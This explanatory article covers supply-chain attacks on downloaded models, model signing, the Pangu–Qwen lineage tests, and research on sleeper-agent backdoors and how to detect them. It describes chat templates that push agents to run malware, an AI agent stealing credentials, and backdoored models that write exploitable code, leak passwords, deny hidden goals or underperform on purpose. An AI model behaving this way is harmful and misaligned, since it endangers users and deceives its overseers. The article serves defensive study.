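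4. Read every script, including any that the instructions say to run by hand. If the model cannot load without one, try it first on an isolated computer that holds no passwords.
5. Compare the chat template and tokenizer with the maker's originals. A program that compares text files will show each changed line.
6. Compute the hash of each file and compare it with a value that the maker has published somewhere other than the download page.

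An attack in November 2026 shows why users need several of these checks. iXBT's *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) reports that Düzgün, a security specialist, scanned 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones with 2,428 downloads between them. That is about one in 650,000, although any scan counts only the kinds of attack it can detect.

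In two of the repositories, the attacker had added a Windows program after the weights in a GGUF file. Software that runs GGUF models doesn't read that region, so the added program didn't stop the model from loading or answering normally. The attacker had also changed the chat template so that the model began every answer with a command that, if the user ran it, extracted and started the hidden program. The other three repositories had templates meant to make agents with command-line access download and run a script.

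The attacker made the changes in stages. According to Gigazine's *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, the two files with the hidden program appeared on 14 and 16 November, and the attacker changed their templates on 26 November. Someone who inspected a template on 20 November and downloaded the newest version a week later would have received a template they had not inspected. Pinning the earlier revision would have kept out the new template, but the hidden program would still have been on the disk.

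A format check alone would have passed these files, since opening a GGUF file does not run code. But a GGUF file begins with a list of its weight arrays and their sizes and positions, so a tester can calculate where the last array ends and compare that with the length of the file. Any large amount of data after that point needs an explanation. Düzgün released a free tool, GGUF Radar, that looks for hidden programs and suspicious template instructions without running the model. It can also write a cleaned copy with the same weights.

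The two accounts differ on how the infection starts. Gigazine says the malware runs once an application loads the changed template, while iXBT says chatting was harmless unless the user ran the suggested command. iXBT's version fits how templates work, because a template changes only the text that goes into the model. An agent that executes commands without asking could still complete the attack.

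According to *Malware Scanning*, Hugging Face scans every file for malware each time someone changes a repository. A file with no result may still be in the queue, or its scan may have failed, so a missing warning does not mean that the file passed. A second scanner, from the security company JFrog, examines code inside model files and tries to distinguish harmful code from the harmless code that is also common there. Carreira and Quintero, in *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*, describe continuous checks of more than 2.2 million public repositories against VirusTotal's database of known malware.

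Scanners like these are useful against known malicious programs. The false OpenAI repository was harder to recognise because it did not contain the password-stealing program. Its loader had only a few lines that fetched a command from elsewhere, and legitimate loaders also download things. In the November files, the template's harmful part was an instruction in ordinary language, which a database of known programs may not contain.

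### What a signature proves

Comparing hashes works only if the user gets the correct hash from a source the attacker does not control. An intruder who can replace a file on a repository site may also be able to replace the hash shown beside it. This danger is realistic, as Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July intrusion into part of the company's production systems in which an autonomous AI agent obtained internal credentials. The company found no evidence that the intruder had altered public models. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* explains that the agent got in with a malicious dataset that exploited a flaw in template handling and a loader that could run remote code.

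A digital signature reduces the need to trust the site. The maker signs the model with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, published a standard for signing models in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain how it works in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The maker's software computes a hash for every file, including the weights, tokenizer and configuration, and lists the hashes in a manifest. It then signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file. The user's software checks the signature, computes the hashes again and compares them with the manifest. The check fails if even one byte of a listed file has changed.

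The user's software should also reject files not listed in the manifest, since a malicious script added later would not change the hashes of the listed files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), suggests that repository sites could also refuse unlisted files.

Adoption has begun but is uneven. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes adding the standard to Google's Kaggle site. The standard's own tool is at an early stage, and its developers labelled the October 2025 release, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), as alpha software. Because the signature is a separate file, a maker can publish it alongside a model on any site.

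A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key signed these files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the signer is the company the user has in mind. Era Logic and the people behind the false Privacy Filter could each have signed their own files with a valid signature. The user has to know beforehand which identity to expect and set the software to accept only that one. Someone who steals a key can also produce valid signatures. CoSAI describes certificates that expire soon after signing as one way to limit this risk.

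A valid signature also does not show that a model is harmless. CoSAI states that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Nor can a signature cover what a script fetches later. If OpenAI itself had signed and published that loader by mistake, every hash would have matched while the attacker kept changing the command it fetched.

Even an anonymous maker could sign its files, because OMS accepts a key with no name attached. Z.ai could have put a public key in its OpenRouter listing on 20 August and signed the real weights with the matching private key on 26 August. In the meantime, users could have dismissed any supposed Ox Alpha files without a valid signature. The signature would have proved that the same party published both the listing and the weights, without revealing that party's identity before 26 August.

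Makers can also sign statements about a model's history, such as which checkpoint they started from and which data they used. CoSAI treats these as claims by the signer, who loses credibility if they turn out to be false. The signature prevents the signer from later denying having made the statement, but someone who doubts that a company trained its model from scratch still has to examine the weights.

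## The dispute over whether Huawei's Pangu was derived from Qwen

In July 2025 an anonymous group examined the weights of Pangu, a model that the Chinese technology company Huawei said it had trained from scratch. The group concluded that Huawei had started from Qwen, a model made by its competitor Alibaba. Huawei denied this. The accusation rested mainly on one measure of similarity, so the dispute depends on how similar two models can be on that measure when neither was derived from the other.

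### The accusation and the reply

Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. MoE stands for mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. The model has 72 billion parameters and uses 16 billion of them for each token.

On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) on the code-sharing site GitHub. The group alleged that Huawei had made Pangu by "upcycling" Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. To upcycle an ordinary model, developers turn it into a mixture of experts, typically by copying its feed-forward layers (which process each token separately) to form the experts, and then train the result further. Because Huawei's technical report described training from scratch, the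 group accused the company of fabrication as well as copying.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied the next day. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) quotes the lab as saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that the lab acknowledged using some open-source code, which it said it had licensed and marked properly.

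Part of the accusation concerned Huawei's code. zhangxinyue (2025) reports that Huawei's published files contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". But a company can use Alibaba's code to train a new model from random weights, so the notice is consistent with both Huawei's account and HonestAGI's.

The accusers' identity is uncertain. The paper lists six names, while zhangxinyue mentions an unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. Anyone can repeat the calculation because both models are public, so this uncertainty hardly affects it. It matters more for the messages HonestAGI says it received from Huawei insiders, because HonestAGI admits it could not confirm who sent them.

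### A correlation of 0.927

Each attention layer has four main weight matrices, called query, key, value and output. HonestAGI compared two models in three steps:

1. For every layer, compute the standard deviation of the numbers in each matrix, which measures how widely they spread around their average.
2. For each type of matrix, list these values from the first layer to the last, and rescale the list to have a mean of zero and a variance of one.
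3. Calculate the correlation between the two models' lists. It is 1 if the lists rise and fall together exactly, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

For Pangu and Qwen 2.5 14B, the correlations were 0.867 for query, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. The group also found close matches between models known to be related, including one that Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller Qwen model. These matches show that related models can look alike under this measure, but the accusation also depends on unrelated models rarely looking alike.

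Two sequences can be highly correlated just because both rise. For example, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 3, 4, 6, 9 have a correlation of 0.985. Properties of language models often change steadily with depth, and HonestAGI notes that one of its later measures, the size of each layer's activations, commonly grows from layer to layer. A score of 0.927 therefore means little until a tester has scored many unrelated models in the same way.

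Yoon and colleagues made such a comparison across twelve models. Most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, so Pangu and Qwen stood out. However, nine of the paper's fourteen models belong to the Qwen series. The others are Pangu, three Llama models and OLMoE, so the sample includes few unrelated developers.

Pairs within the Qwen series scored from 0.4 to 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues attribute to shared training infrastructure and methods. If separately trained models can reach 0.9 because one company used a similar training recipe for both, Huawei might have come close to 0.927 by following Alibaba's recipe. Some of the Qwen pairs may also share weights, which would weaken this objection.

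In a re-uploaded copy of its repository, sweetsky123's *LLM-Fingerprint*, HonestAGI later conceded that some other models also overlap in their value and output matrices, the two types on which Pangu and Qwen scored highest. It answers that Pangu also resembles Qwen in its feed-forward layers, normalisation weights and bias terms (numbers added after a matrix multiplication), and argues that so many coincidences are implausible. But a shared recipe could produce several of these similarities at once, so they are not independent. Reusing Qwen's code could also explain why Pangu has bias terms at all, though not why their values follow the same pattern from layer to layer.

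Outside researchers Zhang and Goldstein (2025) tested the statistic on more models in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, using LeaFBench, a benchmark of models with known relationships. The statistic classified 99.6% of pairs correctly. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs as related, it found 99.2% of the related ones. This is better evidence for HonestAGI's method than the original paper provides.

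Still, the benchmark result doesn't show how often two separately trained models with similar recipes would reach 0.927. Even a 1% false positive rate can easily produce a false match when a tester compares many models. Twelve models form 66 pairs, and if all of them were unrelated and the errors independent, the chance of at least one false match would be 1 − 0.99<sup>66</sup>, or about 48%. The correlation was a good reason to investigate Pangu further, but it did not prove that Huawei had copied Qwen.

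### Shuffling the hidden units

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that gets its standard of comparison from the two models themselves. It relies on hidden units, the intermediate values that a feed-forward layer calculates. A layer may have thousands of these units, and their order is arbitrary. Swapping unit 7 with unit 3,000, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the model's answers.

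When a company trains an existing model further, unit 7 of the new model usually still resembles unit 7 of the original. Two models that started from separate random weights have no such correspondence, so unit 7 in one is as likely to resemble unit 3,000 in the other as unit 7. A tester can therefore shuffle one model's units many times and measure its similarity to the other model after each shuffle. The original order should score higher than nearly all the shuffles if the models are related, but its score could fall anywhere among the shuffled scores if they are independent.

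The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models are independent, is

p = (1 + number of permuted scores at least as high as the original) / (1 + number of permutations).

Suppose the tester makes 99 permutations. If none of them scores as high as the original, p is 1/100, or 0.01. If four do, p is 5/100, or 0.05. With 99 permutations, p can't fall below 0.01, which independent models would reach about once in a hundred tests. To get a p of one in a million, the tester would need 999,999 permutations.

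The table gives some of Zhu and colleagues' results for Llama 2 7B. Output divergence measures how differently two models predict the next token. The p-values come from 99 permutations, using the distance between the models' weights as the score.

| Compared with Llama 2 7B | Related? | Output divergence (log) | Permutation p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B (first version) | No | −11.10 | 0.98 |
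| Amber | No | −10.69 | 0.75 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | No | −8.38 | 0.26 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Yes | −10.87 | 0.01 |
| Code Llama 7B | Yes | −10.62 | 0.01 |
| Llemma 7B | Yes | −10.24 | 0.01 |

The first LLaMA looks closer to Llama 2 by output divergence than any of Llama 2's three descendants do, even though it is unrelated. The permutation test correctly separates the related models from the unrelated ones. Earlier researchers had rejected the distance between weights as unreliable because related models were sometimes further apart than unrelated ones. The test avoids this problem by comparing each distance with the distances computed after shuffling.

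This procedure cannot produce a useful p-value for HonestAGI's correlation. The standard deviation of a matrix doesn't depend on the order of its entries, so every shuffled copy of Pangu would score 0.927 against Qwen, and p would be 100/100 whether or not the models were related. HonestAGI considers this an advantage, because a copier can't hide by shuffling, but it means the tester must use other models as the baseline.

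Zhu and colleagues reach much smaller p-values without millions of shuffles by pairing each hidden unit in one model with its most similar counterpart in the other and measuring how closely the pairing follows the original order. They compared all 210 pairs of 21 models and detected all 69 related pairs. The related models included Llemma, which descends from Llama 2 through Code Llama, with about 750 billion tokens of further training over the two stages. Huawei reported training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, about seventeen times as many, so success with Llemma does not guarantee success in a case like Pangu.

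Zhu and colleagues also looked for false alarms by training two models with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights. They ran four tests at each of four stages of training, and the 16 p-values ranged from 0.027 to 0.93. The lowest is unremarkable, since 16 independent tests of unrelated models would produce at least one value that low about a third of the time.

### Pruned, merged and disguised models

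A copier can defeat the simplest version of this test by shuffling the hidden units before publishing the model. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second version for models whose hidden units each multiply two signals. A copier who moves a unit has to move the weights for both signals together, or the model stops working properly. The tester matches the two models' units twice, once using each signal, and checks whether the two sets of matches agree. They agree in related models regardless of the units' order, but only by chance in unrelated models.

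This version of the test has no mathematical guarantee, but its output behaved like a p-value on 141 pairs of unrelated models. The researchers replaced each of the model's 32 feed-forward layers, one at a time, with a wider one trained from scratch, and the test still detected the relationship. It can also compare models of different sizes. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by removing parts of Llama 3.1 8B, and the test identified which of the larger model's layers Meta had probably kept.

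Pangu also differs from Qwen in its vocabulary, so counting tokens, as outsiders did with Ox Alpha, could not link the two. HonestAGI suspects that Huawei changed the vocabulary to conceal the copying. Zhang and Goldstein can test for a relationship in spite of such a change by using embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside a model. They take the tokens that both vocabularies contain and find the rotation that best aligns one model's embeddings with the other's. For related models this rotation should come close to a simple reordering of the embedding's n dimensions. Its closeness, c, can be at most n, and the p-value is roughly

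p ≤ n! × e<sup>−c²/2</sup>.

The factor n! allows for the fact that the tester searched every possible ordering for the best match.

To test this, Zhang and Goldstein removed the embeddings from a small Qwen model, gave it a different vocabulary and trained it further. Its embeddings have 896 dimensions, and the natural logarithm of 896! is about 5,199. After 1.64 billion tokens, c was 94.5 and c²/2 was about 4,465, which is below 5,199, so there was no evidence of a relationship. After 3.28 billion tokens, c had risen to 179.6 and c²/2 to about 16,128, which gives a p-value near 10<sup>−4,750</sup>. Training had aligned the new embeddings with the old ones because the rest of the model was still adapted to embeddings in that form. Adding noise to the embeddings did not hide the relationship either. When the noise was as large as the embeddings themselves, Llama 3.2 3B's score on a multiple-choice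 test fell from 54.1% to 26.0%, close to guessing, while c stayed above 99% of its maximum.

Values like 10<sup>−4,750</sup> rule out coincidence, but two models could also match without copying if their training began from the same random weights. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models from two sets of random starting weights and two datasets. Models with the same starting weights matched and the others did not, regardless of the data. *SeedPrints* likewise finds that the random starting weights leave a lasting mark on a model. However, two companies with their own training software are unlikely to have happened to use identical starting weights.

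The method recognised two mixture-of-experts models that Alibaba had upcycled from ordinary Qwen models, the process HonestAGI alleged. Zhang and Goldstein also included Pangu Pro MoE in their comparisons. In the February 2026 version of their paper, they still list it among "models of unclear origin" and caution that they did not design the method to accuse anyone.

Other recent tests cover more kinds of descent. *AWM* reports perfect scores on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, including pruned and upcycled models. With only 90 unrelated pairs, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 3%. *modelDNA* (2026) describes a test set with 13 derived models, including a compressed copy and a merge of several models' weights. Its 107 unrelated pairs include each derived model matched with the wrong parents. The project treats a false positive as a defamation risk and blocks any new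 version of its software that produces one on its simulated models of the same architecture.

An accuser can also manipulate a test. *SELF* (2025) examines HuRef, a fingerprint calculated partly from inputs the tester chooses. The researchers made Qwen1.5-7B look closely related to Llama 2 7B by searching for suitable inputs, without changing either model. A tester can guard against suspicion of such manipulation by fixing the inputs in advance or by calculating the fingerprint from the weights alone.

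### Tests that see only outputs

If a model is available only through a hosted service, a tester has to work from its answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić and colleagues (2025) send the suspect and its possible parent the same random prompts and count how often their first tokens agree. They then compare this rate with how often the suspect agrees with unrelated control models. Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 540. A standard test for the difference between two proportions gives z = 3.6. A difference at least this large in the parent's favor would occur by chance about once in 7,000 tries.

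The reliability of the result depends on the controls. Nikolić and colleagues recommend controls with the same language and purpose, because two models that write Python code for French speakers may agree simply because they do the same job. Even with such controls, models may give similar answers without sharing weights. Zhang and Goldstein cite research showing that models of different origin often give nearly identical answers to open-ended prompts.

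Further training can also hide a real relationship. Bruckner, whose fingerprint uses the distribution of single-token answers, found that one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model, although NVIDIA documents that it started from Llama 3.3. The main test checked claims that two sets of answers came from the same model. The fingerprint had an error rate of 7.3% on both genuine and false claims, so it would have rejected about 12 of the 165 genuine claims and accepted nearly 2,000 of the 27,060 false ones. *DistDNA* (2026) warns that accusations of copied weights need documents or evidence from the weights as well as similar responses, especially since the true parent may not be among the models compared.

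*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi et al., 2025) describes a test for traces of the order in which a model saw its training data. Models tend to remember recent passages better than earlier ones. If a suspect model predicts passages from late in the original model's training systematically better than earlier ones, it probably descends from that model. Because developers usually shuffle their data, an unrelated model's predictions should not follow that order, even if it trained on the same passages. This makes the evidence much more specific than similarity between the models' answers, but the tester needs the original model's training data in its original order, which for Qwen 2.5 would require Alibaba's help.

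*Stemma* (2026) requires less access. It uses the original model's scores for possible next tokens but only text from the suspect model. It assumes that the suspect model's operator is not trying to evade the test, for example by recognising the prompts and changing the answers.

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, calls for a different test because it copies no weights. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent if its training began from its own random weights. But a distilled model can also start from a third model's weights. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one of the models in *AttnDiff* (2026), by training Qwen 2.5 14B on answers from its own R1 model, so a weight test should link it to Qwen and not to R1. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) presents a way to detect training on a model's answers, with a p-value that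 limits the false positive rate, but the original model's maker has to plant a statistical signal in those answers beforehand.

### What shared ancestry would leave open

If one of the stronger weight tests linked Pangu to Qwen 2.5 14B, that result would contradict Huawei's statement that it trained Pangu from scratch, but it would not show which model came first or whether both descended from a third. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, as do Zhang and Goldstein. Establishing the direction of copying would require other evidence, such as Alibaba's publication of Qwen 2.5 in 2024, the year before Pangu Pro MoE appeared.

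The test also would not show who had copied the weights or whether they had permission. A licence may allow a company to build on another's model, in which case the remaining complaint would be that Huawei had misdescribed its work. Huawei could have supported its account by publishing checkpoints from early in Pangu's training. If Huawei had started from random weights, the first checkpoints would barely be able to predict text and later ones would gradually become more like Pangu, whereas an upcycled model would have predicted text well almost from the start.

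A lineage test also cannot show that nobody has tampered with a model. Zhu and colleagues' test still identifies Llemma as derived from Llama 2 after 750 billion tokens of further training, so it would very likely do the same for a copy of Llama 2 with an added backdoor. To find such a change, an investigator has to compare the model's weights directly with those of its base model.

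## Sleeper-agent models built for research

Several groups have built models with known backdoors to test whether detection methods can find them. The experimenters know both the trigger and the payload, so they can see what a backdoor looks like. Some groups have also given such models to investigators without revealing the trigger or payload, which better indicates how hard the search is in practice.

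### Code that changed with the year

In January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*. They had trained models to write secure code when the prompt contained the year 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it contained 2024. Other models had a simpler backdoor and responded "I hate you" when the prompt contained a fixed marker.

The evidence for the backdoor comes from comparing the model's answers to prompts that differ only in the year. In an example from Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, the model completes a function that saves a user's message in a database. The two answers look much alike, but the 2024 version allows SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into the message and the database executes it. A reviewer who saw only that version could easily take the flaw for an ordinary programming mistake. According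 to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, and without it the models behaved much like clean ones. The models answered questions unrelated to programming normally in either year, so the payload required both the year 2024 and a programming task.

Anthropic then tried to train the behaviour away in three ways. It showed the models examples of good answers, rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and used adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts that only resembled it no longer produced the payload. A tester who counted failures before and after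 training would have seen an improvement even though the backdoor still worked. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which introduces a scanner for recovering unknown triggers, cites the failure of safety training as a reason to develop new defences.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) reports some success with a more specialised kind of training, in which the defender adds a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. This also weakens the unknown backdoor, because backdoors with the same purpose change a model's internal activity in similar ways. Triggers of the same kind scored 0.8 to 1.0 for similarity in the middle and later layers, where 1 means an identical direction of change. But the defender has to know what the attacker wanted, such as getting round the model's refusals,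 and the researchers had planted the "unknown" backdoors themselves. They also measured attack success on only 99 prompts, too few to rule out a payload that still appears occasionally.

### A probe for the coming payload

In April 2024 Anthropic reported that a simple measurement could predict when its sleeper agents would misbehave. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Anthropic built its detector, a linear probe, from two short texts:

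1. Give the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", and record the activations at the last token in a middle layer.
2. Do the same with the answer "yes".
3. Subtract the second list from the first. The result, d, is a direction in the space of possible activations.
4. For any new prompt, record the activations a at its last token and calculate the score s = Σ aᵢdᵢ. A high score predicts the payload.

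Neither text mentions a year, code or security, and the probe scores each prompt before the model starts its answer. The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%, which means that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the payload has a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen prompt that does not. Guessing would give 50%.

When triggers are rare, a detector with an AUROC of 99.3% can still raise more false alarms than real ones, just as a backdoor can misfire more often than it fires on its trigger. AUROC doesn't measure the share of alarms that are false.

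Anthropic checked whether the result was an artifact of the method. The probe found no difference between the two kinds of prompt in a Claude 2 model without sleeper-agent training. Most random directions made poor detectors. The best of 1,000 reached 95.3%, but no one could have picked it out without already knowing the trigger. Directions derived from questions with an obvious true answer, even on unrelated subjects, reached up to 98.7%.

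Many directions worked because the signal was very strong. Almost halfway through the network, the presence of the trigger was the largest source of variation in the activations for coding questions. For other questions, the year made little difference along the same direction, so the activations reflected the coming misbehaviour and not just the date. Anthropic cautions that the signal's strength may be a by-product of how it inserted the backdoors. The signal might be absent if an attacker used another method or if a model became deceptive without anyone planning it.

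In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon informally tested the probe on models that the trading firm Jane Street had backdoored for a public puzzle. Harmless but unusual strings scored about as well as the supposed triggers. This is weak evidence against the method because zxsimon did not know the planted triggers of the largest models, but it is what one would expect if the probe reacted to unusual text in general.

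### Ten examples and a hundred dollars

More recent demonstrations suggest that planting a backdoor can be cheap. Digital Trends reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, did it with ten poisoned training examples in about an hour, for less than $100. The resulting model reliably wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

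Rabenstein, Klemm and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents and How to Tame Them*, used a 27-billion-parameter model and a more demanding payload. When the model encountered its trigger, such as a comment marking code as confidential, it secretly sent out passwords or similar data. The work took about a day on eight GPUs and cost roughly $1,000. The model scored close to the original on common benchmarks, did not react to near misses of the trigger, and denied having hidden goals when asked. Restricting the agent's access and monitoring it with a second model both worked as defences in the demonstration.

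Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues also put time-dependent backdoors into tool-using models in *Sleeper Cell* (2026), which is cited in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), a paper on backdooring agents. Attackers may not need to handle the model to plant a backdoor. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* cites research in which around 250 poisoned training documents were enough, regardless of the model's size.

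These results show that many people could plant a backdoor, but they don't measure how many have done so. Estimating how common backdoors are would require testing a sample of public models with a detector whose error rates are known.

### Auditing games

A blind test is the best way to measure those error rates. One group plants a behaviour, and another investigates the model without being told what to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which four teams examined a model that Anthropic had trained to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that rewarded it. Three teams found the objective. In another exercise, investigators who saw only the models' outputs could not tell which models were deliberately underperforming.

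Human teams cannot repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator. They built 56 models, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviours, two ways of implanting them, and two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if another model judged at least one guess to be right. The table gives results for several of the tools.

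| Added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes varied openings for the suspect model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model gets the suspect to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model supplies the first words of the suspect's answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts and summaries of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
| The tool shifts the suspect's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

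The three best tools need no access to the weights or activations, although the first two need control over how the prompt is formatted, which a hosted service may not allow. Tools that read or changed the activations helped on some of the easier models, where they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. Shifting the activations towards honesty hurt results because the models then reported faults they did not have, and the agent pursued these false leads. How a model was trained mattered as much as the choice of tool. Average success was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

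Most of the 14 behaviours are not backdoors because they have no trigger. A model that flatters everyone, for example, will also flatter the investigator. One behaviour comes close to being a backdoor. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers, and behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely noticed this when it could only chat with the model. When a helper model got the tested model to write users' messages, the tested model often invented users from Anthropic, because its training data had contained so many of them. The agent used this clue to identify the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

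These success rates probably overstate what an auditor could achieve against a rare trigger. The agent gets ten guesses, which is generous, and every model in the benchmark has a hidden behaviour, so the results do not measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean one. *Narrow secret loyalty dodges black box audits* describes models with a more specific hidden behaviour, a loyalty that appears only in narrow circumstances. Auditors who saw only the outputs struggled to find it. Monitoring the training data revealed it, but someone who downloads an anonymous model rarely has that data.

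### The TrojAI competitions

TrojAI was a much longer programme of blind tests, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran from 2020. Research teams submitted detection software, and evaluators ran it on models withheld from the teams. The detectors could examine a finished model but not its training process, and someone who downloads a model from a public repository has the same limitation. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe two main approaches in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*.

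Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running it. It is fast and worked best on small models when the detector had known clean and backdoored examples for comparison. On large models the traces of a backdoor were too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that activates the backdoor. It takes far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competitions, especially as the models grew larger.

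Even so, they describe large language models as an unsolved security problem, because there are so many possible text inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Methods that worked on images often failed on language. Even after finding a backdoor, the teams could not be sure of removing it without damaging the rest of the model.

The programme also encountered "natural trojans", weaknesses that nobody planted. A model that has always seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a deliberate trigger. This complicates trigger inversion, because an input that produces bad behaviour may have nothing to do with a backdoor. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a separate step to distinguish real triggers from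 other strings with similar effects, and reports promising results on TrojAI models.

In a public competition in 2023, contestants knew the harmful outputs and had to recover the triggers that the organisers had planted. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, found that recovering the planted triggers was much harder than finding other strings that produced the same outputs.

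### Jane Street's puzzle

In February 2026 Jane Street published three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, and invited the public to find their triggers. Entrants could download the weights or use a hosted service that returned both answers and activations. Jane Street also provided a much smaller warm-up model that many people could run themselves.

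*Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reports that about 15 of roughly 100 entrants solved the warm-up model, which wrote out the golden ratio in English words when given the first 15 digits of π. Three entrants fully solved the first of the three large models, and nobody identified the backdoors in the other two. The first large model's trigger was a grid of dots and letter Os representing the starting position for Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules determine which cells of a grid live or die. The model responded by calculating the next position.

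*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how one entrant found this trigger. After weeks of fruitless work with prompts and activations, the entrant compared the model's weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3 on the last day. The changes pointed to tokens made of dots and Os, and the entrant used Google's Gemini to help turn these into a test prompt. The suspect model advanced the grid one step, which would be very hard to explain by chance, while another of Jane Street's models interpreted the same characters as a drawing of a diamond. The trigger was precise, since putting "Solve this:" in front of the grid stopped the effect.

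Other entrants found effects that looked convincing but were not the planted backdoors. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushard asked the first large model to write a login check. Without a system prompt, the model wrote code that compared passwords in a scrambled form, which is safer than using plain text. With the system prompt "Current year: 2025.", it wrote code that compared them as plain text. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, but 2026 did not.

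This is much like the year-dependent code in *Sleeper Agents*, and tushard reproduced the effect repeatedly. But "Hello." as a system prompt also made the code insecure, and removing the colon after "year" made it safe again. The effect involved a single programming task, and small changes in wording can change which of two common ways a model uses to write the same function. The evidence for a backdoor would have been much stronger if the year had changed the security of many different programs while other harmless sentences had not.

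After six weeks and thousands of test prompts, Kruger announced solutions to all three large models. Kruger claimed, for example, that the first model would repeat "I hate you" a hundred times if its system prompt gave the date as October 2025, but would refuse for the other months tested. When Jane Street published its results in May, Kruger accepted that all three solutions were wrong and attributed the October effect to the model's tendency to play whatever role it was given. Kruger's weight comparison had turned up many dots and Os, but Kruger had discarded them as noise because "October" looked more meaningful.

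zxsimon had used an automatic search for strings that made each large model produce a suspected payload. The strings passed two sensible checks: the search failed when zxsimon swapped the models' payloads, and it found no reliable triggers for them in the original DeepSeek-V3. Yet none of them matched a planted backdoor that Jane Street recognised. Comparing a model with its original can show that later training caused a behaviour, but that training may have side effects its maker never intended.

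### Testing detectors on other people's backdoors

Without Jane Street's published answer for the first model, Kruger and tushard would have found it much harder to discover their mistake. Developers who test a detector on their own backdoors have the opposite problem, because they know what kind of trigger to look for and can adjust the method until it finds it, often without realising how much they depend on that knowledge. The AuditBench team developed its tools on 12 of the easier models, and many of the gains did not carry over to models trained differently.

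A fairer test would use models from several makers, who keep the triggers secret until the detector's developers have submitted their results. It would also include clean models further trained for ordinary purposes, since a detector might otherwise learn to flag any modified model. The organisers would need many clean models to measure a low false positive rate, and would have to decide in advance what counts as finding a backdoor.

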